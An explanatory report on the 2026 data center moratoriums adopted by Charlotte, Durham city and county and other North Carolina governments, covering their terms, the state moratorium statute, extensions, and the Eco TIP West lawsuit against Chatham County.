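# The Charlotte and Durham data center moratoriums of 2026

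## What did Charlotte and Durham pause?

On May 4, 2026, the city council of Durham, North Carolina, voted unanimously to stop approving new data centers for 60 days. On May 26, the council of Charlotte, the state's largest city, held a public hearing on a 150-day pause. It adopted the pause unanimously on June 8, according to WFAE's *Charlotte City Council approves 150-day data center moratorium* (2026). In a moratorium like these, the council passes an ordinance that temporarily stops the city from accepting or approving certain development applications.

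Both councils have since extended their pauses. Durham's now runs to May 2027 (WFAE, *Durham County joins a growing list of areas*, 2026). Charlotte's 150-day pause would have ended on November 5, but on October 26 the council voted unanimously to extend it to October 18, 2027 (Turner, *Charlotte extends its data center moratorium for 11 months*, 2026). The city treats that date as the latest the pause could end.

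According to the City of Charlotte's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), Charlotte stopped accepting, processing and approving applications for new data centers. Neither city shut down any data centers. Charlotte's existing ones may keep operating, and projects approved before June 8 may continue construction. In slides for a council committee on June 1, City of Charlotte staff (2026) also proposed exempting facilities that mainly serve the internal operations of a business, hospital, government body or similar user, as long as they do not sell data processing to outsiders as a primary service. Under that exemption, a bank could still build a server room for its own use, but a company could not apply to build one and rent it out.

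Durham's pause has a similar gap for small server rooms and equipment that are "incidental and subordinate" to another permitted use, according to INDY Week, a Durham newspaper. The pause also applies only within the city limits, and most data center construction in the area has been outside the city. Much of it has been in Research Triangle Park (RTP), a large research and technology park that lies mostly in Durham County. The county's commissioners adopted a separate nine-month moratorium on August 24, with wider exemptions.

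### What a data center is, and why new ones are larger

A data center is a building, or part of one, that houses computers for storing and processing data. The smallest are closets in ordinary offices. When someone plays a video online, a server in a data center finds the file and sends it. Opening a hospital record or running a payroll program "in the cloud" works in much the same way.

North Carolina has had data centers for decades. At least 93 were operating in June 2026, according to *Data center moratorium fever for NC local governments* (Thomae, 2026). Durham County's tax office has confirmed 14, INDY Week reported, and all but one date from before 2000. Most are small, though sizes range from around 3,000 square feet for one run by the agriculture company Syngenta to about 293,000 for Dell's, the largest.

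Artificial intelligence has led companies to plan more and larger data centers. Training a large AI model and answering millions of users' requests with it takes many chips running at once, and the chips need electricity both to compute and to stay cool. Cloud storage and internet-connected household devices add to the demand, but Thomae names AI as the main reason companies have announced more than 20 new projects for the state since the start of 2025. Digital Moore's Chapel, an approved campus in Charlotte, would have 2.34 million square feet of data center space, about eight times the size of Dell's building in Durham County.

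The industry classifies data centers by size and by whom they serve. It usually measures size by power demand in megawatts (MW), or millions of watts. Charlotte's June list of four pending projects includes an example of each kind of data center that comes up most often in the local debate.

An edge data center is a small one that sits near its users to shorten delays. American Tower, a Boston-based company, proposed one in Charlotte of up to 40,000 square feet and 3 MW. A colocation data center rents space and power to many customers for their own servers; Digital Uptown, at 165,000 square feet and 12 MW, is the example on the list. Hyperscale data centers are very large, and the two in Charlotte are Digital Moore's Chapel, at 400 MW, and AREP Powerhouse, at 300 to 500 MW. *Data centers in North Carolina*, from the data vendor Cleanview, describes them as campuses for companies such as Amazon,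 Google and Meta. It also counts enterprise data centers, which a company runs for itself, and Syngenta's fits that description.

Floor area is a poor guide to power use. The projects on Charlotte's list range from roughly 75 watts per square foot for the edge and colocation projects to about 170 for Moore's Chapel and between 240 and 400 for Powerhouse. These are planning figures and could change, but they cast doubt on INDY Week's statement, which circulated in the Durham debate, that an average data center of 20,000 to 100,000 square feet uses about 100 MW, as much as 80,000 homes. At the densities on Charlotte's list, a 100,000-square-foot building would draw roughly 7 to 40 MW.

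### How a project ordinarily gets permission

A North Carolina city keeps its zoning and building-site rules in a single code, often called a Unified Development Ordinance (UDO). The code divides the city into districts and lists the uses allowed in each. If the list already includes what a developer wants to build, the project is allowed by right, meaning that staff check the plans against the written standards and the elected council doesn't vote. Digital Uptown took this route and was already in permitting when Charlotte's council considered the pause.

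If the district does not allow the use, the developer has to ask the council for a rezoning, which changes the uses allowed on the land. The council holds a public hearing before deciding and may refuse. Many large projects go through conditional zoning, a rezoning tied to a particular site plan and a set of conditions, so the developer cannot later build something else. Charlotte's council approved Powerhouse this way in 2023 and Moore's Chapel in 2025. American Tower's rezoning was still pending in June 2026.

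Developers need a building permit before construction, whether or not the project needs a rezoning. A moratorium can interrupt the process at any of these stages. Cary, a town next to Raleigh, suspended rezoning applications, development plans and building permits, according to ABC11's *Cary approves temporary pause on data center development* (2026). A pause mainly adds to the council's power over by-right projects, where it otherwise has no say, because the council could already vote against any rezoning.

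A pause depends on the zoning code having a term for the use being paused. Charlotte's Unified Development Ordinance uses "telecommunications and data storage facilities", and defines such a facility as one "accessed only by employees, that houses computer systems" for sending and receiving information. The definition covers telephone switching systems, cloud storage and server farms, and doesn't distinguish them by size, so a pause on that use covers both a 3 MW edge site and a 400 MW campus.

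Durham's code had no data center category. Sara Young, who directs the joint city-county planning department, told the county commissioners in August that developers had gotten earlier data centers approved as light industry, flex office or flex warehouse space. For some of them, she said, "we didn't even have records that they had been turned into data centers." After the city adopted its moratorium, the department began asking applicants to disclose whether a property would become a data center. Of the 13 local governments on Charlotte's June list, only Charlotte had defined a data center in its code before its moratorium.

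### The other moratoriums in North Carolina

Durham and Charlotte followed smaller places that had already paused data centers. Charlotte's staff dated the earliest pause on their list, in rural Gates County, to June 2025, but that date is doubtful. Axios (2026) placed the Gates vote in the weeks before February 23, 2026, and CityView (2026), a Fayetteville news site, also put it in 2026. By early May, towns and counties from the mountains to the Triangle had pauses. *Calls for a Pause on Data Center Construction*, from the environmental campaign group NCLCV, listed Clay, Madison and Watauga counties as well as several of those in the table below.

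Some of these pauses came after developers had withdrawn the projects that prompted them. In Apex, Natelli Investments withdrew its proposal in early March, and the town council approved a one-year pause in April, according to INDY Week's *Apex approves one year moratorium on data centers*. Developers also withdrew a large project in Mooresville, north of Charlotte, before the town adopted a 12-month pause on November 2. Town officials cited the many other jurisdictions that had adopted pauses, according to WSOC-TV's *Mooresville approves 12-month ban on new data centers* (2026).

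The pauses vary widely in length, even between neighbors. Mount Airy chose 60 days (WFDD, *Mount Airy joins growing list of communities pausing data center development*, 2026). Four days later, the commissioners of surrounding Surry County chose two years, the longest pause in the table (Diaz, *Surry County enacts two-year data center development moratorium*, 2026). Nearby Davie County chose one year (Laissle, *Davie County passes one-year data center moratorium*, 2026). Greensboro's council chose 180 days on an 8–0 vote with one recusal, according to the trade blog TradesmenUp. In Raleigh, community groups wanted 32 months (Rivadeneira, *Concejo Municipal de Raleigh frena por seis meses un proyecto*, 2026), but the council chose six, and only for "major" data centers (DoRaleigh, *Raleigh City Council Recap October 6, 2026*, 2026).

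A moratorium's size threshold matters at least as much as its length. Cary's draft exempted facilities under 25 MW until the council cut the figure to 1 MW. The final version would stop a project the size of American Tower's or Digital Uptown's, which the draft would have allowed. Durham County set its threshold by floor area, at 100,000 square feet, and only three of its 14 confirmed data centers are larger than that.

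The last column of the table gives a threshold or exemption where officials or reporters named one.

| Place | Date adopted | Length | Threshold or exemption | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gates County | June 2025 (disputed) | 1 year | | City of Charlotte |
| Kings Mountain | Feb. 2026 | 6 months | | City of Charlotte |
| Chatham County | Feb. 2026 | 1 year | | City of Charlotte |
| Canton | Feb. 2026 | 1 year | | City of Charlotte |
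| Brevard | March 2026 | 90 days | | City of Charlotte |
| Boone | March 2026 | 1 year | | City of Charlotte |
| Apex | April 2026 | 12 months, to April 27, 2027 | | INDY Week |
| Wendell | April 2026 | To Dec. 31, 2026 | | City of Charlotte |
| Orange County | April 2026 | 1 year | | City of Charlotte |
| Rowan County | April 2026 | 1 year | | City of Charlotte |
| Swain County | April 2026 | 1 year | | City of Charlotte |
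| Durham (city) | May 4, 2026 | 60 days; now to May 2027 | Exempts small incidental server rooms | INDY Week; WFAE |
| Harnett County | May 2026 | 1 year | | WFAE |
| Charlotte | June 8, 2026 | 150 days; now to Oct. 18, 2027, at the latest | No size threshold; staff proposed exempting facilities for internal use | City of Charlotte; City of Charlotte |
| Davie County | July 2026 | 1 year | | Laissle |
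| Mount Airy | July 16, 2026 | 60 days | | WFDD |
| Surry County | July 20, 2026 | 2 years | | Diaz |
| Greensboro | Aug. 18, 2026 | 180 days | | TradesmenUp |
| Durham County | Aug. 24, 2026 | 9 months, to May 2027 | Exempts sites up to 100,000 sq. ft. with closed-loop cooling and no diesel backup | INDY Week; WFAE |
| Cary | Aug. 27, 2026 | 18 months, to Feb. 2028 | Exempts sites under 1 MW | ABC11 |
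| Raleigh | Oct. 6, 2026 | 6 months, to April 6, 2027 | "Major" data centers only | DoRaleigh; WFAE |
| Mooresville | Nov. 2, 2026 | 12 months | | WSOC-TV |

The table is far from complete. INDY Week reported that Frank Muraca, a policy researcher who tracks the votes, had identified 46 local governments with a data center moratorium by late August. According to TradesmenUp, the North State Journal found 14 counties and 20 municipalities in early September, up from 11 and 17 a month before. TradesmenUp also cited a tracker that lists 40 local measures, 32 of them still active, but includes measures on cryptocurrency mining and battery storage. Muraca's count may be higher partly because it covers governments that had ever passed a moratorium, even if it had since expired. Raleigh and Mooresville have acted since these counts.

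Muraca also observed that most of the places with moratoriums had no active data center project. A pause had little effect there. The decision was harder in Charlotte, which had four projects pending, and in RTP, which is home to nearly 400 companies, many of which rely on data processing.

Some local governments did not adopt a moratorium. Fayetteville's council voted 6–3 on April 27 to wait 120 days before considering a year-long one, as people in the audience chanted "shame". Two weeks earlier it had suspended work on an ordinance to regulate data centers, so the city had neither a moratorium nor data center rules, though staff thought developers would wait to see what the council did. Sanford and Lee County rewrote their development rules instead of adopting a moratorium, which local officials warned would create a "legal quagmire".

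By contrast, the council in Rockingham, a small city east of Charlotte, voted 4–1 in September to rezone land for a $1.2 billion data center that would employ 30 people, according to WSOC-TV's *Rockingham approves rezoning request for data center* (2026). With so few jobs, the project's main local appeal was tax revenue. The city manager said a visit to Maiden, where Apple opened a data center more than a decade ago, had persuaded some council members. Apple's site had become Catawba County's largest taxpayer, and Maiden had built a new town hall, fire station and community center while the county lowered its property tax rate.

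### Timeline

The Charlotte entries follow the dated record that the City of Charlotte keeps on its website.

- May 4, 2026: Durham's city council adopts a 60-day moratorium.
- May 11: Charlotte staff brief their council on data centers and on the projects then in progress.
- May 26: Charlotte holds its public hearing on a 150-day moratorium.
- June 1: Charlotte staff present the legal framework and the list of pending projects to a council committee.
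- June 8: Charlotte's council adopts the moratorium, to run until November 5.
- August 24: Durham County's commissioners adopt a nine-month moratorium, 4–1. The city's own pause by then runs to May 2027.
- October 12: Charlotte holds a public hearing on an extension.
- October 26: Charlotte's council extends its moratorium.
- May 2027: The Durham city and county moratoriums end, unless officials change the dates again.
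- October 18, 2027: Latest end date for Charlotte's moratorium.

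## What does North Carolina law require of a moratorium?

North Carolina's cities and counties may pause development only within the limits set by one statute, the General Assembly's *§ 160D-107. Moratoria*. It covers what a local government may pause and for how long, the hearing it must hold first, the reasons it must put in writing, the projects it must exempt, and how a developer can challenge the moratorium.

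North Carolina law lets local governments adopt "temporary moratoria on any development approval required by law". Eco TIP West's *Complaint* (2026), from a developer's suit against Chatham County, quotes the state's definition of a development approval, which covers written permissions that a builder needs before starting work, such as zoning permits, site plan approvals and building permits. These are either administrative decisions, in which staff check plans against written rules, or quasi-judicial ones, in which a board weighs evidence much like a court. A rezoning is neither, because the elected council decides it as a matter of policy. On a strict reading, then, the statute does not authorize pausing rezonings, although Charlotte's staff listed American Tower's rezoning as paused. This makes little practical difference, since the council could vote the rezoning down anyway.

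Local governments may not use a moratorium to gain time to write new housing rules. The North Carolina General Assembly added this restriction to the law for counties in 2011. *Hit the Pause Button* (Lovelady 2023), an explainer from the University of North Carolina's School of Government, interprets it narrowly, so a town short of water or sewer capacity could apparently still halt all construction, including homes. The restriction does not protect data centers, because they are not housing.

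The statute sets no maximum length for a moratorium, but the duration must be "reasonable in light of the specific conditions" that prompted it and no longer than the local government needs to resolve them. A year could be lawful for a county that has not started drafting its rules, but even sixty days could be too long once the rules are drafted.

### The 60-day line

For a moratorium of 60 days or less, the council or county board must hold a public hearing and publish a newspaper notice at least seven days before the hearing. A longer moratorium must follow the ordinary procedure for changing zoning rules, which requires publishing the notice twice, according to Lovelady. Charlotte's staff allowed two weeks for this, between their briefing on May 11 and the hearing on May 26.

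Durham's original 60-day moratorium was the longest it could adopt under the quicker procedure, and Durham's code also lets a short moratorium skip Planning Commission review. Any extension that brings the total to 61 days or more must follow the longer procedure, so a council cannot avoid it by adopting consecutive short moratoriums. Durham therefore had to give the fuller notice for any extension.

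A local government can skip the notice and hearing rules only in "cases of imminent and substantial threat to public health or safety".

### Charlotte's four statements

A moratorium ordinance must contain four statements when the council adopts it. Charlotte city staff drafted theirs as bullet points on slides for the June 1 committee meeting, a week before the vote. A court would judge the ordinance, not the slides, but the draft illustrates what the law requires and where a city can fail to comply.

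**The problem, and the alternatives the city rejected.** Charlotte's staff cited concerns about environmental effects, energy and water. They also said that the data centers under construction are larger than the city's existing ones. This is their most concrete reason, because their own project list had two campuses of 300 MW or more. The statute also requires a city to name the other courses of action it considered and explain why they were inadequate, but the slides listed none. Staff did mention the city's "limited legal authority" under a 2024 state law against down-zoning. That might explain why the council could not tighten its rules immediately, but it also raises the question of what rules the city could adopt when the moratorium ends.

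**The approvals covered, and how pausing them would help.** This statement is the strongest of the four on scope. The pause applies to the "acceptance, processing and approval of applications" for a use that Charlotte's code already defines, so a developer can tell whether it covers a given building. Staff could have made the statement more precise by listing the permits involved. The explanation of how the pause would help is weaker. Staff described the problem as the emergence of data centers, "in particular hyperscale facilities", but the pause covers data centers of every size. They argued that it would give the city time for research, which is a reason to pause large projects but does not explain why small ones had to wait too.

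State law requires the city to give an end date for the moratorium and explain why it needs that long. The draft set the end date at November 5, or earlier if the council adopted data center standards before then. It said 150 days would leave time to research the effects and consult the council and the public, but the same reason could be given for 90 or 300 days.

**Tasks and schedule.** Staff listed specific tasks. An environmental consultant would do independent research, a group from several departments would recommend policies, and staff would take proposals to the council and residents. The statute also requires a schedule, but the slides said only that recommendations would reach the committee in late summer. The City of Charlotte later published a fuller schedule, with 75 days of study ending August 22 and another 75 days to propose and adopt any code changes. That schedule also helps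 to justify the length of the pause, which the draft did not do.

### Projects that a moratorium cannot stop

Unless there is an imminent threat to public health or safety, a moratorium does not apply to:

- a project with a valid building permit;
- a project whose application for a special use permit the local government has accepted as complete;
- development in an approved "site-specific vesting plan";
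- development on which someone has already spent substantial sums "in good-faith reliance on a prior valid development approval";
- a subdivision plat, the map that divides land into lots, if the local government accepted it for review before calling the hearing on the moratorium.

Several of these exemptions rest on vested rights, which protect a developer from rules that change partway through a project. Without them, a council could stop a project after the company had received permission and poured the foundations. Some vested rights come directly from statute. For example, a developer with an approved vesting plan has them even before spending any money on construction. Charlotte's staff treated approved conditional rezonings as such plans, so the city's two hyperscale campuses were exempt.

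Courts developed another form of vested right, called common-law vesting. The developer must show that it had a valid approval, relied on it in good faith and spent a substantial amount as a result. The statute gives no dollar figure. Money spent before the approval doesn't count, because the developer can't have spent it in reliance on the approval.

A developer with only a pending application has a weaker protection called permit choice. If the rules change while the application is pending, the developer may choose to have it judged under the old ones. The moratorium statute applies permit choice "when permit processing resumes", which suggests that a complete application has to wait until the moratorium ends but can still be judged under the earlier rules. Companies therefore have a reason to file between the notice of a hearing and the vote. On June 1, Charlotte's staff told the committee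 that state law exempts every project with a complete application. The statute has no exemption that broad, though it doesn't appear to stop a city from exempting more projects than it must.

A local government needs an "imminent and substantial" threat to skip a hearing, but only an "imminent" one to override the exemptions. Read literally, that makes it easier to halt a project that already has a building permit than to hold a vote without notice, which seems odd. Charlotte's staff advised that the city would need factual evidence in either case. That would be hard to produce for most data center proposals, because the usual fears concern water, power and noise over years of operation at a facility that hasn't been built yet.

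### Extending a moratorium

A local government may extend a moratorium only if it has taken "all reasonable and feasible steps" it proposed in the original ordinance and if new facts and conditions warrant more time. The extending ordinance must include the same four statements as the original, along with the new facts.

These conditions discourage a council from adopting a short pause and renewing it out of habit. They also make the original schedule of work important again at renewal, when a city that promised a consultant's study and draft rules by a certain date has to show that it took reasonable steps to produce them. A city that promised little has less to prove at renewal, but its first ordinance is easier to challenge.

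Charlotte's pause now lasts up to 497 days, more than three times the original 150. The city plans to use the extension to hire a consultant for detailed mitigation requirements and policy language, and to let its task force finish its recommendations. Much of this resembles the work planned for the original period. If a developer challenged the extension, the city would need to explain what it had learned since June that it could not have known then, and needing more time would not be enough by itself.

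### Going to court

Anyone "aggrieved" by a moratorium may ask a state court for an order blocking its enforcement. The court must schedule an expedited hearing, and both trial and appellate courts must give the case priority. Without an expedited hearing, a 150-day moratorium could end before a judge heard the case.

The local government must prove that it followed the procedural requirements, whereas usually the person suing must prove a violation. The sentence that sets this rule is loosely drafted, because it refers to the requirements "of this subsection", which deals only with lawsuits. Lovelady takes it to mean the statute's requirements for moratoriums generally, which is the only reading under which the sentence would have much effect. It's less clear who must prove whether a moratorium's length is reasonable, since that isn't only a question of procedure.

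Under a separate state law, a city or county that loses a lawsuit must pay the winner's attorney's fees if the court finds that it violated an unambiguous limit on its authority or denied a developer permit choice.

### The Eco TIP West lawsuit

The main test of these rules so far has come from Chatham County, southwest of Durham. On February 11, 2026, its commissioners unanimously adopted a moratorium of up to 12 months on data centers and cryptocurrency mining in the county's unincorporated areas (Chatham County, 2026). On April 23, Eco TIP West, a land development company, sued for damages and asked the court to declare the moratorium invalid and the company's own project exempt.

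The company owns more than 400 acres in the Moncure Megasite, which the county rezoned for heavy industry in 2018 and promoted to large employers. It planned a data center of about 750 MW there, including cryptocurrency mining, nearly twice the size of Digital Moore's Chapel in Charlotte. The company's manager is Kirk Bradley, a member of the state university system's Board of Governors, according to North State Journal's *Chatham County faces lawsuit over data center moratorium* (2026).

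Eco TIP West bases its claim to an exemption partly on statements the county made on October 29 and 30, 2025. Duke Energy wanted proof that the zoning allowed a data center. On October 29, Eco TIP West's lawyer told the county that the project would lose its place in the queue for power without a letter by 5:30 that afternoon, and the county issued a document that day. On October 30, after the water utility confirmed that it could serve the site, the planning director added that data processing was allowed there "by right". The company argues that this gave it a vested right immediately, even without further spending. It calls the document a zoning permit, but the county had titled it a "Zoning Interpretation". The state defines an approval as something a developer needs before starting work, so a letter confirming what the code already allows may not qualify.

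The rest of the claim depends on what Eco TIP West spent. The company attached invoices for $11,313,768 and listed more than 20 county, city and state approvals. Almost all date from 2022 and 2023, and they cover demolition, grading, water and sewer lines, a driveway, a retaining wall and a sign. State law counts demolition and grading as development, which helps the company. But the same work would have prepared the site for a factory, so one could argue that the company spent the money on an industrial park and decided on a data center later.

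Eco TIP West also invoked the permit choice law, having filed a site plan at 3:09 p.m. on the day of the vote. The county took the plan off a review board's agenda a week later. Eco TIP West argues that the law entitled it to a decision without waiting for new rules, even though the moratorium statute refers to the time when "permit processing resumes".

Its arguments against the moratorium as a whole vary in strength, and the strongest concerns alternatives. The statute requires the county to state which alternatives it considered and why they were inadequate. Chatham's ordinance has only one sentence on the subject, which states that the county looked for other solutions and found none.

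The company also argued that a year was too long because the county could amend its code in under 90 days. Staff had planned four months of study, then six to eight months for the amendment. The county manager had first suggested six to eight months in total, but the commissioners chose a year. Bradley, the company's manager, told them at the hearing that six months would be enough, which is longer than the 90 days claimed in the lawsuit.

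The company also appears to have misread the ordinance when it argued that the county had paused "new zoning regulation[s]" instead of development approvals, which would put the ordinance outside the statute. In the passage the company quoted, those words appear to describe when the moratorium ends, either on February 11, 2027, or when the county approves new regulations. Elsewhere, the ordinance stated that all development approvals were subject to the pause.

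Eco TIP West also alleged that commissioners had settled the matter privately with data center opponents before a meeting on January 20 and had kept this from the company. It made the allegation "upon information and belief", meaning that it did not yet have proof. The commissioners did add the item to their agenda at the start of that meeting. But the statute requires notice of the formal hearing, which was held on February 11, and Bradley spoke there, as did the company's lawyer and its engineer. The company's account of what the county manager told commissioners in January is more damaging for the county. The company says that when he was asked about legal risks, he replied that there were no active applications or projects that a moratorium might affect, although he had known about the company's project since October.

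Chatham County explains in its *Data Center Moratorium* that it needed time to study best practices, potential impacts and standards before permitting any projects, citing water, energy, noise and pollution. It has said much less about the exemption. The county attorney wrote in a March 17 letter that the planning department had "carefully reviewed" the request and found the project not exempt, but gave no reasons. The county had not filed a formal response to the suit when North State Journal reported on it in May.

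By mid-September, Eco TIP West had won at least part of its case. Law360's *NC Judge Exempts Data Center Developer From 1-Year Ban* reported that a state judge exempted the company from the moratorium. Law360 also reported that the judge "rejected" the moratorium, so the scope of the ruling is uncertain. An exemption would free only one project from the moratorium, whereas a ruling that the ordinance was invalid would free them all. It is also unclear whether the county has appealed.

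### What the case means for Charlotte and Durham

A trial judge's decision does not bind judges in other cases. Unlike Chatham, Charlotte recognized its approved projects as exempt from the start, so their developers do not need to bring Eco TIP West's central claim. Charlotte would be more vulnerable to a challenge over its written statements, especially if the final ordinance said as little about alternatives as the June draft.

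Eco TIP West also argued that a county cannot justify a pause by citing water and electricity when it has no power to regulate either. Charlotte has a stronger case on water because it runs its own water utility, but it would face much the same objection on electricity because state regulators oversee Duke Energy. Speakers at Charlotte's May hearing raised another argument from the Chatham suit, that the law against down-zoning prevents a city from removing data centers from the uses it already allows by right. If that is correct, a developer could argue that the city is pausing projects to write rules it has no power to adopt.

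No lawsuit against Charlotte's or Durham's moratorium is known, though a recent one may not have been reported yet. In Forsyth County, a proposed moratorium failed around October 1 after the county attorney warned of possible legal challenges, according to *Forsyth rejects data center moratorium proposal over legal concerns* (Laissle, 2026).

On October 28, Amanda Robertson, chair of the Chatham County commissioners, spoke at an event calling on Governor Josh Stein to halt data center construction across North Carolina (Taylor, 2026, *Chatham County Leaders and Environmental Activists Call for Statewide Data Center Moratorium*). Section 160D-107 gives local governments the power to adopt moratoriums, so Stein would need some other legal authority to do this.

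## How did Durham go from 60 days to a year?

Durham's moratorium began as a two-year proposal. In April 2026, city council member Nate Baker asked the council to stop approving data centers, data processing facilities and cryptocurrency mines while staff studied them and wrote rules, according to INDY Week's *Durham could impose a two year data center moratorium*. Baker wanted the city to act "before it becomes a problem here in our city", and Mayor Leo Williams indicated support. Action Network's petition, *Stop Data Centers & Crypto Mining in Durham!*, asked for 32 months, which it described as the longest the state allows. State law sets no maximum, but the city would have had to show that it needed 32 months.

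Some of the supporters' concerns were about the buildings. Bonita Green, who heads a community development group in the Merrick-Moore neighborhood, said residents already live with noise from Interstate 885. Charla Rios, an artist, cited the drought and a 15% rate increase that Duke Energy had proposed. Leslie St Dre founded Community Land and Power, the housing and environmental justice group that led the campaign. St Dre also objected to AI itself, citing its effects on mental health, the economy, policing and immigration enforcement. Zoning can address noise but not how the police use a data center's computers, so even two years of study would have answered only part of the campaign's case.

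Durham doesn't seem to have been reacting to a particular project. In a memo to the council, Baker wrote that the city had observed "a recent increase in inquiries and potential applications" for data centers and cryptocurrency mines. That could mean developers had approached Durham, but INDY Week, reporting on the May vote, placed the inquiries in nearby counties and described the city's concern as possible expansion into Durham. Charlotte had stronger evidence of an urgent problem, with four projects already on its list. Durham's council still had a reason to act early, because the city's code had no category for data centers and staff could have approved one as light industry without a council vote.

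### The cut to 60 days

On May 4, the day of the public hearing, the city cut the proposal from 24 months to 60 days. In Sound Rivers' *Unanimous vote for Durham data center moratorium* (2026), Samantha Krop said the city made the change because planning staff had realized that Durham's Unified Development Ordinance (UDO) limits moratoriums to 12 months. Krop is the nonprofit's Neuse Riverkeeper, an advocate for the Neuse River. The city attorney, Kimberly Rehberg, confirmed the 12-month limit. INDY Week instead attributed the cut to the lack of a review by the joint city-county Planning Commission, an advisory board. Without that review, the council could adopt a moratorium of no more than 60 days.

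Both reasons appear to be correct, and neither is enough alone. The cap ruled out Baker's two years but would have let the council adopt one year that night. The council couldn't do that because the commission hadn't reviewed the proposal. If the commission had reviewed it in April, the council could have gone straight to 12 months.

About 40 residents came to support the moratorium, and Krop said nobody spoke against it. Andrea Cazales, a nurse, argued that a city known for medicine should prevent harm instead of reacting to it. Gabriella Lott, a real estate analyst, argued that data centers use so much land and so many resources that they would set back the council's efforts on housing costs and economic development. According to Krop, even council members who usually favor development objected to putting data centers on land that could hold housing. In the ordinance, the council also cited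 electricity and water use, greenhouse gas emissions, noise and pollutants.

Many of the speakers thought 60 days was too short. Mimi Kessler, a retiree active in local housing and development issues, called it "window dressing" and wanted the pause to last forever. State law requires moratoriums to be temporary, so the council couldn't have used one to do that. But council members were also disappointed with the length. Shanetta Burris said 60 days "just feels like 60 seconds to me", and Baker thought the city needed at least 24 months for hyperscale data centers.

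The council nonetheless voted unanimously for the 60 days. That was too little time to write zoning rules, but Krop described the short pause as a way to avoid a gap until the city could adopt a longer one. It served that purpose, because the council replaced it six weeks later, before it expired in early July.

### The 12-month moratorium

On June 15, the council extended the pause to 12 months, according to *Durham County Passes Data Center Moratorium, Keeps the 100,000 Square Foot Exemption*, by the river conservation group Haw River Assembly. The extended pause runs to May 2027, but published accounts don't give the day. Twelve months from the June vote would end in mid-June, so the council appears to have counted from its first vote, which would put the end around May 4. Durham County's nine months, counted from August 24, would end around May 24. If both estimates are right, only the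 county would have a pause for about three weeks, although officials describe the end dates as aligned.

The moratorium covered much the same uses in June as in April. According to Citizen Portal, a site that summarizes public meetings, the ordinance title the mayor read in April covered "data centers, cryptocurrency mining, and related high impact data processing facilities" within the city. Govly, which tracks government meetings for contractors, described the June extension in nearly the same words. The term "high impact" leaves some room for argument over small facilities, although the city's exemption for small server rooms resolves the clearest cases.

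Durham also amended its code (TC2600002) to allow longer moratoriums. Under the old code, any moratorium over 60 days had to go to the Planning Commission, and none could last more than 12 months. The amendment removed both rules, according to a staff memo cited in Hoodline's *Durham County Vote On 12‑Month Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Govly (2026) reported that a joint committee of city and county officials discussed the change on June 3, and that the Planning Commission recommended it even though it would end the commission's own role in reviewing moratoriums.

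The city and county share a planning department and a development code, but each governing body had to approve the amendment for its own area. The county commissioners did so unanimously on June 22. INDY Week reported that board chair Mike Lee told the audience the hearing concerned only the code, although Hoodline's headline had suggested that the commissioners would vote on a moratorium that night. The board could not vote on a moratorium until July 13.

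The amendment applies to a pause on any type of development, so a future council or county board could pause something other than data centers for longer than a year without first asking the Planning Commission. State law would still require a hearing, written reasons and a reasonable length. Durham lost a local check, but that check only advised elected officials, and most other places' pauses in 2026 suggest that they could manage without it. For data centers, removing the cap will matter most if the council wants more time after May 2027. The council had wanted 24 months but chose 12 in June, probably to match the pause that the county was then considering.

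### Would large projects have needed city approval anyway?

Durham's moratorium applies only inside the city limits. On May 4, Baker argued that this mattered less than it seemed. Hyperscale data centers need water, Baker told INDY Week, and a developer who wants city water must have the site annexed into the city. Baker thought it "almost impossible" for such a project to fall under the county's jurisdiction outside RTP.

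The argument is persuasive for a very large campus that cools its computers by evaporating water. A 300 MW project in Apex would have used up to a million gallons a day, according to Haw River Assembly, and it's hard to see how a developer could get that much in rural Durham County without a public utility. Annexation requires a city council vote, so the council could refuse such a project with or without a moratorium. County staff also saw utilities as a way to control data centers, and in August they proposed considering new rules on extending public services to them.

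Baker acknowledged RTP as an exception to this argument, but it is a large one, because most of the area's data center construction has taken place there. Treyburn Corporate Park, an industrial park in the north of the county, may be another exception, since county staff expected companies to want small data centers there. The argument also depends on how much water a project needs. Air cooling or closed-loop cooling can reduce that, and an ordinary small data center needs far less than a hyperscale campus. Baker was probably right about the largest projects outside RTP, but Durham still needed a county decision to cover the places where companies were most likely to build.

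### Why did Durham County choose differently?

The county's discussion began the same day as the city's first vote. Nida Allam, vice chair of the Board of County Commissioners, had asked for the discussion and thought the city could later join the county in a 12-month moratorium. Commissioners asked staff about existing data centers, resource use, pollution and potential tax revenue. Stephen Valentine wanted a moratorium as soon as possible but also spoke of "the fiscal needs of our county".

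By the June hearing on the code amendment, the drought had become a larger part of the debate. Ashley Daniels pointed out that the city was telling residents to conserve water, and asked what equivalent order a data center would receive in a drought and who would enforce it. Danielle Purifoy, a lifelong resident, exaggerated when she said Lake Michie, one of Durham's reservoirs, was dry, but the shortage was real. In late August, Haw River Assembly said the lake was six and a half feet below normal. At the time, the city was buying water from Cary and residents were under mandatory restrictions.

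Durham County's *Orden del día* (2026), the Spanish version of the August 24 agenda, explains that county staff ultimately proposed nine months so that the county's pause would end with the city's and the two governments could write rules together. Staff worried that stopping every application would "unduly" ("de manera indebida") hold back companies that needed small data centers, especially in and around RTP and at Treyburn. They recommended limiting the moratorium to projects over 100,000 square feet so that smaller enterprise and edge data centers could go ahead.

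The commissioners approved the moratorium 4–1 "with modifications", according to Durham County's *Board of County Commissioners Regular Session Highlights from August 24, 2026* (2026). Lee, Valentine, Michelle Burton and Wendy Jacobs voted for it. Allam, who had started the county's discussion in May, voted against it because she opposed the exemption for smaller data centers. But she also proposed amendments to strengthen the moratorium, and the board adopted them, Platt (2026) reported in *Durham Data Center Loophole*.

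INDY Week counted four exemptions in the county's moratorium. Accounts of the final version suggest that they work as conditions, and that a new or expanded data center has to meet all of the following to go ahead:

- a size of no more than 100,000 square feet;
- closed-loop cooling, which circulates the same water repeatedly;
- backup power that does not run on diesel;
- a certified estimate of the electricity it will use.

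The last item comes from Govly's *Durham BOCC Regular Session August 24, 2026* (2026), and it may not be the fourth exemption that INDY Week meant. Govly also reported that the commissioners tightened the conditions on cooling and backup power that night. The published agenda described the exemption only by size, so the final version was probably stricter than many attendees expected. Data centers usually use diesel generators for backup, so the condition on backup power alone could exclude many small projects.

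Allam also feared that developers would present data centers as general industrial buildings. Another of her amendments asks companies to disclose their water use, fuel consumption and source of fuel. Every commissioner supported it, though INDY Week noted that it was unclear whether the county could enforce it. Sara Young, the planning director, acknowledged that applicants "could still fib" when her department asked about their plans, but said the county might be able to act later against someone who converted a building.

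### Durham's existing data centers

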